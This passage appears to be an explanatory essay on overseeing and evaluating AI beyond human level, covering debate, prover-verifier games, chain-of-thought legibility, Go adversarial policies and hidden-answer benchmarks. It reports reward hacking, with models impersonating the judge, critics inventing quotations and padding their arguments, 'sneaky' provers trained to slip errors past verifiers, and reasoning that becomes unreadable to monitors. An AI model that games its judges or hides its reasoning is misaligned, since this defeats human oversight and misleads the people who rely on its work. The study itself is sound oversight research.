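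Manipulative arguments can sway human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to read AI debates about detective stories and pick the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style: padding its case, adding jargon, using logical fallacies, or getting the judge to fix on an early impression. The researchers sometimes assigned these styles to the side accusing the real culprit and sometimes to the side accusing an innocent suspect. On average, the styles shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

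The experiment was too small to show which of the four styles worked. Liu and colleagues also kept only manipulated debates that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of rhetoric in general. But training would also select for persuasive tricks, and much more thoroughly. This undermines debate's central claim, because a trick that works equally well for both sides gives a dishonest debater a way to win regardless of the facts.

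### Experiments with weaker models as judges

People are too slow and expensive to judge the millions of answers that training produces, so developers often use a model as the judge, perhaps one from an earlier generation. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker model recognise wrong answers to programming and logic problems. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer. The critic could agree with the answer, so it did not have to defend something false.

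Elasky and colleagues tried five pairs of models. In three, debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points over consultancy, mainly because the judge became less likely to accept wrong answers. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. In the other two pairs, debate made no difference. There the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, as the researchers acknowledge, but it makes sense that debate would help only when the critic has knowledge the judge lacks and the judge uses it.

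Rebuttals made no measurable difference, and a single independent critique provided nearly all the benefit. A single critique requires fewer resources than a full debate, but this result also means that these experiments hardly tested the long exchanges that make debate powerful in theory.

#### Training with debate

None of these debaters had learned from winning or losing. Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a model by having it debate copies of itself, which raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points (*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, 2024). Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind used debate to train a model to solve mathematics problems (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). They were interested in reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better.

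The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed while a version of the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash was trained. In ordinary training, the larger model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. In debate training, the same model also learned to act as a critic, which earned a reward when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers had an answer key but used it only for measurement.

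In ordinary training, the judge's approval kept rising while the number of right answers peaked and then fell. The model had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions did so by 30% of the way through training. When training included a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer and the model's accuracy held up. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in ordinary training and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the answer key. The stability matters more than the small improvement in the peak, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

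In early trials the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every debate, because the judge was impressed by length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by penalising critiques that exceeded a limit of up to 150 words, although a short limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. They think debate training will probably teach the players to fool the judge unless something restricts them.

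Another experiment used a weaker judge, which had to answer in fewer than fifty words without reasoning first. The critic learned to invent quotations from the solution and put its accusations in capital letters, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply made the judge more accurate and largely restored the solver's accuracy. So extra turns can help when the judge is weak, even when the debaters behave badly.

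In another test, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train the critic. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately when they rewarded it for classifying solutions itself, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. This was perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or its decisions were too noisy to learn from.

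## Training models to write solutions that weaker readers can check

In debate, an opponent points out flaws to the judge. Trainers can also reward a model for writing solutions so clearly that a weaker reader can find any mistake unaided. Legibility is how easily such a reader can follow and check a written solution. The usual way of making models better at mathematics does nothing to preserve legibility.

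### Why rewarding right answers can make solutions harder to read

A language model usually writes out its reasoning, or chain of thought, before it gives an answer. If trainers score only the answer, training favours reasoning that makes a right answer more likely and does not penalise reasoning that no person can follow. For example, it will favour doing a calculation in three different ways if that makes a right answer slightly more likely.

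In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model on grade-school word problems and rewarded it only for right answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each question in several ways. Late in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, though they still ended in the right answer.

The researchers then gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that the judges became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on. They made nearly twice as many errors on its solutions as on those from a less heavily trained model. The decline was largest on questions the model often got wrong, where checking is most useful.

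### The prover-verifier game

Kirchner and colleagues wanted a model whose solutions have two properties borrowed from interactive proofs. Completeness means that the prover gives correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, even one from a prover trying to fool it. Both are needed because a verifier could avoid rejecting correct solutions by accepting everything, or be sound by rejecting everything. The sum-check protocol has both properties, apart from a small, calculable chance of error, but researchers can only try to approximate them with language models.

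Their method trains a large prover and a small verifier in alternating rounds:

1. The prover writes many solutions to each problem, and some are wrong by accident. The verifier learns to score the right ones above the wrong ones, using an answer key.
2. The prover trains against this verifier. A line in its prompt tells it which of two roles to play. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.
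3. The round ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions convince the verifier as well as the helpful prover's right ones do.
4. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and train a new verifier from the original starting model. A trick that worked in one round is then less likely to work in the next.

Unlike the fixed judge in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the verifier here learns from the tricks that fooled its predecessor.

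One of OpenAI's examples is about Aliya, who is 3. Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly gave Shawna's age as 9 but then wrote that 5 × 9 = 36. By the third round, it gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. The arithmetic is now right, so the reader has to go back to the question to see that Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, not five times.

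Kirchner and colleagues prove that a stable outcome of the game exists exactly when completeness and soundness are both achievable, assuming the provers can produce any solution. The verifier first commits to a way of scoring solutions, and the prover then finds its best response. If the verifier would accept even one wrong solution, the sneaky prover would find it. Real models can't search that thoroughly, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will succeed.

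#### What can go wrong

The verifier may learn to recognise the sneaky prover's style instead of its mistakes. This happened when the researchers tried a reward that put giving a correct or incorrect answer, as the role required, ahead of being convincing. The two roles soon wrote so differently that a tiny classifier could tell them apart, and a verifier could then score well without checking the mathematics. The reward that worked best gave a flat penalty to any solution less convincing than average, whether it was right or wrong. Under it, the two styles became harder to tell apart in later rounds.

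Training also depended on the verifier's size. It worked when the verifier had been trained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the computing power used to train the prover. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover wrote nonsense. One solution to the problem about Aliya opened with sentence after sentence about defining "useful concepts" and ended with a sum of money. When the verifier was as large as the prover, accuracy was high but legibility was poor, possibly because the sneaky prover could predict the verifier's mistakes too easily. The researchers can't rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems.

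### The legibility tax

For the main human test, Kirchner and colleagues collected 15,983 judgements from people who had 45 seconds per solution. They recruited 75 judges and left out four who did no better than chance. Judges became faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions from one round to the next. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as those of the original model, and many more of them were correct.

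This is the most important result, because the prover was trained only to write solutions that a small model would accept, and people benefited too. There is weaker evidence that people find the later sneaky solutions harder to catch. It comes from a pilot with only ten judges, who saw the rounds in order over a month and so may have improved with practice or grown tired.

The prover was clearer but less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that it solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be correct. This difference, called the legibility tax, is large for school problems, and a company competing on accuracy would be reluctant to accept it.

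Kirchner and colleagues think their measurement may be too pessimistic because the model had to work out the problem and explain its solution in the same text. Most people would do worse in an exam if they had to hand in their first attempt. They suggested letting one model reason freely and training a second to turn the result into a readable solution.

Another weakness is that the verifier's training labels come from the final answer, as in outcome reward. The judges were asked about the solution and not just its answer, but the game does not directly penalise bad reasoning that reaches a correct answer.

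### Training a translator

Kim and Lee tried the suggestion to use a second model. They trained a solver only for right answers, then stopped training it. A translator rewrites each of the solver's solutions so that a small verifier can check it. The game is otherwise similar. A faithful translator tries to make a convincing case for the solver's answer, and a sneaky one, which sees the correct answer, tries to do the same for a different answer.

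Their accuracies on 1,024 grade-school problems were:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for right answers | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the older game | 22.3% |

The translator almost eliminated the tax, but it is meant to keep the solver's answer and did so 99.8% of the time, so its accuracy was bound to be close to the solver's. The 22.3% figure also exaggerates the advantage. Kim and Lee changed several details of the older game, and they point out that their prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may have caused much of its accuracy loss.

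The evidence that the rewritten solutions are easier to check is thin. The sneaky translator took longer to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, so the verifier had become harder to fool, but no people judged the solutions. The models were also small and old. The solver and translators came from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, and the verifier had 1.5 billion parameters.

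Kim and Lee say that the faithful translator's solutions became shorter and more structured. In the one example they print, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. The faithful translator's final version gives 42 for yesterday and 126 for today, then gives the answer as 168 without showing the last step, the addition. The sneaky translator's final version has the same two steps but gives the answer as 126. A reader can tell which is right only by noticing that the task is to find the total and doing the addition. That is easy here, but on a harder problem the missing step might be the difficult one.

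#### When the solver is wrong

The solver got 43% of the test problems wrong, and on those the translator is supposed to write a clear argument for a false answer. Kim and Lee acknowledge in their proof that the faithful and sneaky translators then have the same task. This would be harmless with a perfect verifier, which would reject both translators' arguments, but in practice the reader's protection depends entirely on how good the verifier is.

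The training reward offers only limited help. When the solver is wrong, a translation that is more convincing than average loses points in proportion to how convincing it is, but one that is less convincing than average loses 2 points, which is always more. A translation that corrects the answer also loses 2 points, because it counts as unfaithful. The translator therefore does best by being only slightly more convincing than average, and it can't earn a reward by pointing out that a line of the solution makes no sense. A useful translator probably needs some way to report mistakes, as a human editor would.

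#### Whether the translation shows how the solver found the answer

Kim and Lee define a translation as faithful if its final answer matches the solver's. The prompt tells the translator to use the same reasoning, but the reward doesn't depend on whether it does. If the solver guessed, or made two mistakes that cancelled out, the translator could supply a proper argument and still get the full reward. ChatGPT did much the same when it turned a faulty proof about a cubic into valid Lean code.

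Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility, which lets a reader check a solution, from explainability, which lets a reader see how the model reached it. Anyone who plans to trust the model on the next problem also needs to know how it reached this answer. A tidy write-up could even do harm by hiding confusion in the model's reasoning that would have warned the reader.

### How readable the reasoning of recent models is

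The original chain of thought therefore still matters, and researchers have tried to measure how readable it is. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, had a language model grade chains of thought from 0 to 4 for legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether the user can follow the text, and coverage is whether it contains all the reasoning the user would need to reach the answer.

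The researchers graded five models on hard science, mathematics and puzzle questions. As a share of the maximum score, legibility ranged from 97.3% for Qwen3 235B to 99.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and coverage from 95.3% to 99.4%. Models lost legibility marks mostly for repetitive or convoluted passages, and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes switched to Chinese. When the researchers scrambled or encoded the text, the legibility scores fell to 50% or less, so the grader could recognise gibberish. But they graded only attempts that reached the right answer, which leaves out the confused ones, and no panel of people checked the five models' grades.

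In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave a small model the first part of a stronger model's reasoning and had it finish the problem, then repeated this with longer and longer parts. Reasoning that spells out its steps should help the small model even when it sees only a short part. They used about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 models whose full reasoning is public.

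More accurate models tended to write reasoning that helped less, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, was the most accurate of the twelve but ranked eleventh for helpfulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking was an exception, ranking among the three most accurate and first for helpfulness. Emmons and colleagues had scored GPT-OSS-120B at 99.7% for legibility. The two results are compatible because a capable reader can fill in a skipped step without noticing, whereas a small model gets stuck. They suggest that a high legibility score from a strong grader is little evidence that a weak reader could check the work.

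Roytburg and colleagues also had small models judge whether reasoning was correct. In competition mathematics, the more helpful a model's reasoning was, the more often the small judge was right when it called a solution wrong. In graduate-level science, this relationship disappeared once they controlled for length. They think the small judges lacked the necessary facts, and that clear reasoning can't supply them to a reader who can't tell true claims from false ones. They didn't test human readers either.

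The newest models are harder to assess because outsiders rarely see their full reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what three leading developers had disclosed by mid-October 2026. Google DeepMind describes the reasoning of Gemini 4 Argon as "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation", but finds the model harder to monitor than earlier ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Such a model could write clearly and still leave more of its reasoning unwritten. Developers use their own private tests, so nobody can yet compare their scores directly.

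#### Whether readability falls with more training

Kirchner and colleagues showed, in one training run of one model, that training can make a model's writing harder to read. Commenters on *The unintelligibility is ours*, a LessWrong post, argue at length about whether it usually does. Their main example is OpenAI's o3, which wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". A later OpenAI model, GPT-5.3-Codex, used non-Latin script for 0.55% of its reasoning, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The non-Latin words often made sense in context, so a translator might be able to recover their meaning.

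Some commenters think that training for right answers makes a model's words drift from their ordinary meanings unless developers step in. They cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason almost entirely from rewards for right answers. DeepSeek found its reasoning hard to read and trained the next version, R1, partly on readable examples. Others reply that o3 is an exception and suspect a flaw in how OpenAI trained it, because several more capable models from other companies write in much more ordinary English.

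One commenter adds that most of o3's repeated nonsense appeared during safety training, which came after the training for right answers, although o3 already used words in unusual ways before then. Companies seldom disclose whether they have trained a model's reasoning to be readable, so a model with readable reasoning is weak evidence for either side. It seems clear that greater capability doesn't make unreadable reasoning inevitable, but much less clear what a developer has to do to prevent it.

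#### Whether the unreadable parts do any work

If unreadable text is useless padding, developers could remove it and lose nothing. If the model needs it, making the reasoning readable would carry a tax of its own. A 2025 paper by Arun Jose found a lot of unreadable text in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and argued that models get some use out of such text. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, by the blogger nostalgebraist, repeated the R1 measurement with a copy of the model hosted by a different company. Both used 100 graduate-level science questions and had another model score the text, with higher scores for less readable reasoning:

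| | Jose's host | Second host |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Share of attempts scoring 7 or more | 20% | 0% |
| Fully correct answers | 37% | 41% |
| Incorrect answers | 40% | 29% |

About 70% of the least readable attempts in Jose's data gave a wrong answer. On the questions where his copy of the model was least readable, it was wrong 78% of the time, compared with 48% for the other copy. The most likely explanation is that the company running Jose's copy ran it badly, which made both its reasoning and its answers worse. Jose accepted this explanation and said that some of the paper's claims lacked good evidence.

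This shows that R1 did better with readable reasoning, but Jose pointed out that unreadable text could still help a model more than writing nothing. The direct test is to cut the reasoning off where it becomes unreadable and make the model answer from what is left. Nostalgebraist suspects that the model would have lost little, but didn't run this test. Suitable text is also hard to find. *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, another LessWrong post, describes trouble reproducing unreadable reasoning in open models and the limits of using a language model to detect it.

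### From school problems to research

The studies by Kirchner and colleagues and by Kim and Lee both used grade-school problems, which have a known answer and a solution that a person can judge in under a minute. Kirchner and colleagues made solutions easier for people to check by training against a small verifier. Kim and Lee used a translator to keep the solver's accuracy, but they did not test the solutions with human readers, so nobody has shown both results in the same system.

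Research problems lack the answer key that the game uses to train its verifier and to decide which solutions are sneaky. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the verifier could rely instead on whether many attempts agree, but like voting, this can fail when the attempts share a misconception. The difference in ability between the model and the person checking its work may also be too great for the method to work. Their training broke down when the verifier was 10,000 times smaller than the prover, and they suspect that a weak enough verifier can't check the work. Nobody knows how large the corresponding difference is between a mathematician and a model that proves theorems no mathematician could.

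Length is a separate problem from clarity. At a minute a page, a full-time reader would have needed about two years to read the 250,000-page prose draft of the Riemann proof, even if every page had been as clear as a good school solution.

If the translator started from a proof that the proof assistant Lean had accepted, it would never have to argue for a false theorem, which is one of its worst problems. But the game rewards the translator for keeping the final answer, and a theorem's statement already contains that answer. Trainers would instead have to reward it for getting the steps right, so they would need a way to check its prose against the Lean code, which people have so far done one passage at a time.

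## How performance above the human level is measured

Kirchner and colleagues could measure the legibility tax because the answers to the school problems were already known. Examiners usually mark answers using their own knowledge. A chemistry teacher, for example, spots a wrong formula by knowing the right one. If the candidate knows more than the examiner, an unexpected answer could be a mistake or a discovery, and the examiner can't tell which by looking at it.

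Researchers measure performance above the human level in several ways, such as making systems compete, keeping known answers secret, or setting questions that nobody has answered. These methods measure different things, so a system can do very well on one and badly on another.

### Results against opponents

In a game, the examiner only has to know the rules. Chess has used the Elo rating system for decades, and it works just as well for a program that no human can follow. If two players have ratings A and B, the first player's expected score per game is:

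1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With a lead of 400 rating points, the stronger player's expected score is 1/(1 + 1/10), or about 0.91 per game, so that player should score about 91 out of 100 over 100 games. After each game, a player's rating rises if the result was better than expected and falls if it was worse. Because ratings depend only on results, nobody has to judge the moves, and a system's rating can keep rising after it has surpassed the best human players.

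The rating formula gives each player one number, so it places all players on a single scale from weak to strong. Suppose three people play rock-paper-scissors, and one always plays rock, one always paper and one always scissors. Each player always beats one opponent and always loses to the other. All three end up with the same rating, so the formula predicts even odds for games whose results are certain.

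In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found a lot of this circularity at the highest level of Go, although some researchers had argued that it declines in such games as players improve. They trained an adversary program to play against KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. The adversary first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win. It could run KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies but had no access to the network's internal settings. Its training took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

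The adversary first learned to get KataGo to pass too soon. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed while it was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. This worked when KataGo looked ahead very little or not at all. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and trained the adversary again.

In the second, more serious strategy, the adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and letting it be captured. The adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without lookahead. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, the adversary still won 1,007 of 1,052 games. Even at ten million positions per move, an unpatched KataGo lost 72% of the time. Human experts learned the strategy and, without a computer's help, used it to beat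 several superhuman programs.

The adversary is so bad at Go that most amateurs beat it, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Elo ratings can't represent both results. A 97% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 600 points. If KataGo is 2,000 points stronger than some amateur, the adversary should be 2,600 points stronger than that amateur, who should score about one point in three million games against it.

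#### Average strength and reliability

If a program has won 1,000 games in a row, we can be 95% confident that it loses fewer than about 3 in 1,000 games of the same kind. This bound doesn't cover other kinds of games. Sensible Go players don't build their game around surrounding a ring of stones, so the record of the Go program KataGo contained almost no evidence about how it would handle that strategy. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and that training didn't expose its weakness to the strategy either.

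For someone who wants a strong practice partner, the record is the right measure and the ring strategy matters little. A weakness like this matters much more in a system that approves loans or protects a computer network, because some of the people dealing with the system have a reason to look for weaknesses.

The weakness has been hard to fix. Wang and colleagues report that it persisted in versions of KataGo trained against the attack. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-built positions, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different kind of network. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood newly trained adversaries.

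### Questions with hidden answers

Most tasks have no opponent to measure performance against, but an examiner can still set a hard question by working out the answer in advance, or finding someone who has, and keeping it secret. The candidate can't have seen the answer, and marking a response takes much less insight than solving the question.

#### First Proof

A team of mathematicians runs First Proof, which tests AI systems on results that researchers have proved but not yet published. The first round, in February 2026, consisted of ten lemmas (smaller results used to prove a bigger theorem), and anyone could try them for a week with any AI system. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, five of OpenAI's proofs appeared to be correct, as did six from Google DeepMind's system Aletheia, though experts disagreed about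 one of the six. Together the models solved perhaps eight of the ten lemmas at least partly. Publicly available models had solved two in the team's own trials.

Marking the proofs was the difficult part. The mathematician Daniel Litt said that the models also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". They would cite a published theorem as if it were stronger than it is, or make a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) also notes that, without expert review, it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct. A hidden proof therefore saves the examiner less work than a hidden number would, because a model may prove the lemma in a different way, and then somebody has to read the whole argument.

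Nobody could rule out human help in the first round of the First Proof mathematics test either. For the second round, in June, the First Proof team ran the systems itself and had 30 mathematicians vet the answers. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that the best of four systems solved six of the ten problems. That system, from ETH Zurich, used a panel of three chatbots to check and improve ChatGPT's answers. Three of the problems went unsolved by all four systems. Lauren Williams, a member of the First Proof team, thought these were mostly further from anything in the literature than the others.

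The test had only ten questions. If we treat them as a random sample of such problems, a score of six is compatible with a true success rate from 26% to 88%, so we can learn little from the order of the four systems. The test also covered only publicly available models, and it went out of date quickly. Claude Fable 5 found the Jacobian counterexample five weeks after the article appeared.

Even when a problem's answer is secret, a method for solving it may already be published. Several systems solved the second problem by adapting a published solution to a similar problem, in places copying its phrases line by line without citing it. The proofs still count as correct. Working mathematicians need to be able to find and adapt arguments as well as invent them, but the score on that problem measures the first skill more than the second.

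#### TheoPhysEval

The highest score on a hidden-answer test of research work comes from physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from specialists in fields ranging from fluid flow to black holes. A world expert could typically solve one in a day or less. In one problem, a fluid flows over a flat plate, and the candidate must find the width of the main disturbances that form at a certain height. This requires setting up the flow, solving the Navier–Stokes equations numerically and measuring the resulting pattern.

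The researchers wanted a program to mark the answers, so they turned every answer into numbers that are hard to guess. Where the natural answer was a formula, they supplied values for the candidate to put into it. Nobody has to read 50 arguments, but this is outcome marking, and a correct number can come from faulty reasoning.

Each AI model took the test twice, once with web search and once without:

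| Model | Correct out of 50, with web search | Correct out of 50, without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Astra's answers cost less than $3 each on average. Many of the problems depend on formulas from particular papers, yet web search made little difference, so the models seem to have memorised much of the literature. Each model had only one run per condition, so small differences in the table could be luck.

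Astra failed only one question, which was to find a differential equation that would produce a given curve. No other model solved it either. The person who set the question started from the equation and drew the curve, which is much easier than the reverse. Chandra and colleagues admit that the intended solution also involves some play on the wording.

It isn't obvious whether 49 out of 50 is superhuman. Physicists had already solved every question, and none took the test themselves. But Chandra and colleagues don't believe any one person could attempt more than a fraction of the problems, so Astra beats any individual on breadth.

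The problems are fairly routine. The team calls them "turn-the-crank" problems, in which known techniques extend a known result. This is partly because the answers had to be secret. Specialists want to publish important results, and the organisers advised them to, so the test was left with answers that specialists were willing to keep unpublished. Choosing a worthwhile question is a separate skill, and in the team's experience current models are not good at it.

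#### When the answer key is wrong

At first Astra appeared to have failed several more questions. When the team went back to the specialists, the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions, and each corrected solution agreed with Astra's. The specialists had originally got several of the 50 answers wrong, while Astra got one wrong. They weren't working under exam conditions, and some had used AI tools, but this comparison is better evidence of superhuman calculation than the score itself.

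After the final runs, the researchers also found that two questions didn't fully specify their conventions. More than one answer was defensible, so the team had to widen the marking key to allow for the conventions the models had used.

A few wrong entries in an answer key hardly matter for a weak candidate, but they can dominate the result for a strong one. Suppose a fraction e of the key is wrong, the candidate answers a fraction a of the questions correctly, and the two kinds of error are independent. If the candidate never happens to give the same wrong answer as the key, its score is:

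a × (1 − e)

The candidate also loses a × e of the marks for answers that were right. With a key that is 10% wrong, this gives:

| True accuracy | Score | Share of the "mistakes" that are really correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 9% |
| 80% | 72% | 29% |
| 95% | 85.5% | 66% |
| 99% | 89.1% | 91% |

A perfect candidate would score 90%. The test can hardly distinguish between candidates just below that ceiling. A model with 99% accuracy makes half as many mistakes as one with 98%, but its expected score on a 50-question test is less than half a question higher.

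A candidate could score above 90% only by reproducing some of the examiner's mistakes. Developers who trained a model to maximize its score on such a test would teach it those mistakes, which is another version of the problem with rewarding whatever the scorer likes.

Chandra and colleagues note that models score better on their test than on some other physics tests whose problems seem easier to the researchers. They cite recent work suggesting that some of those other tests mark answers inaccurately. A leading model that seems stuck at 85% or 90% on such a test may therefore already be getting all the accurately marked questions right.

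Asking the specialists again whenever a strong candidate disagrees with the answer key is a sensible remedy. It worked here because a physicist who is shown a different answer can usually tell who made the mistake, even after missing it the first time. But it can't reveal a mistake that the examiner and the candidate share, which is a real possibility when both learned from the same papers.

### Problems that nobody has solved

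Solving an open problem is the most direct evidence that a result is superhuman, since people have tried and failed to solve it. There is no known answer to compare against, so the AI system has to produce something that can be checked. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a set of open problems, all chosen so that a program can verify a proposed solution. This makes solutions easy to check, but it excludes any question whose answer is a long proof in ordinary prose.

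OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 was much larger, a collection of mathematics papers by an unreleased model. Reports differ on how many problems the model solved. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, gives no total. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) counts 722 papers about 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) describes the 372 as groups of results and adds that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems.

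These figures are compatible, because they count different things. Some problems have several papers, and not all of the 372 are solved. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quotes the more careful description that the results "either resolve or make substantial progress" on open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, break them down further: OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% and special cases for another 27%. This gives:

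| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 4,000 | Problems OpenAI gave the model |
| 722 | Papers released |
| 372 | Problems on which it reported a result |
| About 234 | Problems it claims to have solved completely |
| About 100 | Problems it claims to have solved in special cases |

The success rate is therefore about 9% counting every reported result and about 6% counting only full solutions. Even 6% would be extraordinary for a list of problems that mathematicians had failed to solve. OpenAI estimates that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and Leech and colleagues very roughly put the cost at $100 to $1,000.

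#### How many of the papers are right

Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, which often come with a short certificate like the one for the Jacobian conjecture. Most of the rest are general proofs, so their credibility depends on Lean code or human readers.

Sources also differ on how much Lean code there is. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues put the share of papers with a complete Lean proof at 42%. In November, Kevin Buzzard wrote on Xena that around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, although the 290 theorems he counts would be 40% of the 722 papers, assuming one theorem per paper. OpenAI had said it would keep adding code, which may explain part of the difference. On the same assumption, around 35% of the papers have a Lean proof of their main theorem, once the 38 or so whose code doesn't state that theorem are left out. For many of these, nobody had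 yet worked through Buzzard's four questions, though he had no reason to expect any to fail.

OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within a day. One had a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two used a construction that depended on it, according to Retraction Watch. None of the three had Lean code. By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 other papers, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

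The three withdrawals out of 722 (0.4%) can't be used to estimate the error rate, because nobody can have read most of the papers carefully in a day. The withdrawals also show that the results are not independent. For example, the paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions, relies on two other new results from the same release, so its proof fails if either is wrong.

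Later work has confirmed at least one of the claims. In a 199-page paper, the model proved that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. This was a major advance, and the paper's result also had a proof in Lean, where the theorem took nine lines to state. The full proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came six weeks later, implies the same bound.

In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman objects to calling these problems solved on the day of the release, before other mathematicians could check them. He believes theorems that Lean has verified, but he regards this as an appeal to authority and says he doesn't know a result is true until he has studied it enough to convince himself. His objection seems right for the papers without Lean code, and a count of solved problems should treat their results as claims.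 When Lean has checked a proof of the correct statement, a human check adds little to our confidence that the theorem is true. Friedman would still lack the understanding he wants, but that is a question about comprehensibility.

#### What a count of open problems leaves out

A problem can be open because generations of experts have failed to solve it or because only a few people have briefly tried. Epoch AI notes that it was hard to tell how much earlier AI solutions to Paul Erdős's problems mattered, or how hard people had tried to solve those problems. One attempt to rank the problems in OpenAI's release found that it claims solutions to 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. AI systems compiled that list of 500, so the ranking of importance also relies on AI judgment.

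The success rate also depends on which 4,000 problems are on the list. A company that chose easier problems would get a higher percentage. Outsiders also can't learn much about how the model fails, because OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the results. In a fairer test, someone outside the company would choose the problems in advance and publish every attempt, as the First Proof team did on a much smaller scale.

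### Checking answers against one another

Sometimes an examiner has no answer key, no opponent and no proof to check, as with a forecast for next year or a chess program's evaluation of a single position. The examiner can still ask related questions and see whether the answers are consistent with each other.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give an example from football. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup. Argentina can't win without getting through the group stage, so the model must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through. If the model gives 40%, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong. An examiner can see this without being able to forecast football matches, but can't tell which forecast is wrong.

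In general, the examiner looks for inputs whose relation P guarantees a relation Q between their true answers. If P holds for the inputs but Q fails for the model's answers, those answers prove that the model has made a mistake.

Fluri and colleagues tested the consistency of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program much stronger than any person. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change who should win. Leela scores positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). On 200,000 random such positions, rotating or reflecting the board changed the score by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of cases, or about 180 positions. A novice could see that at least one score in each of these pairs was badly wrong.

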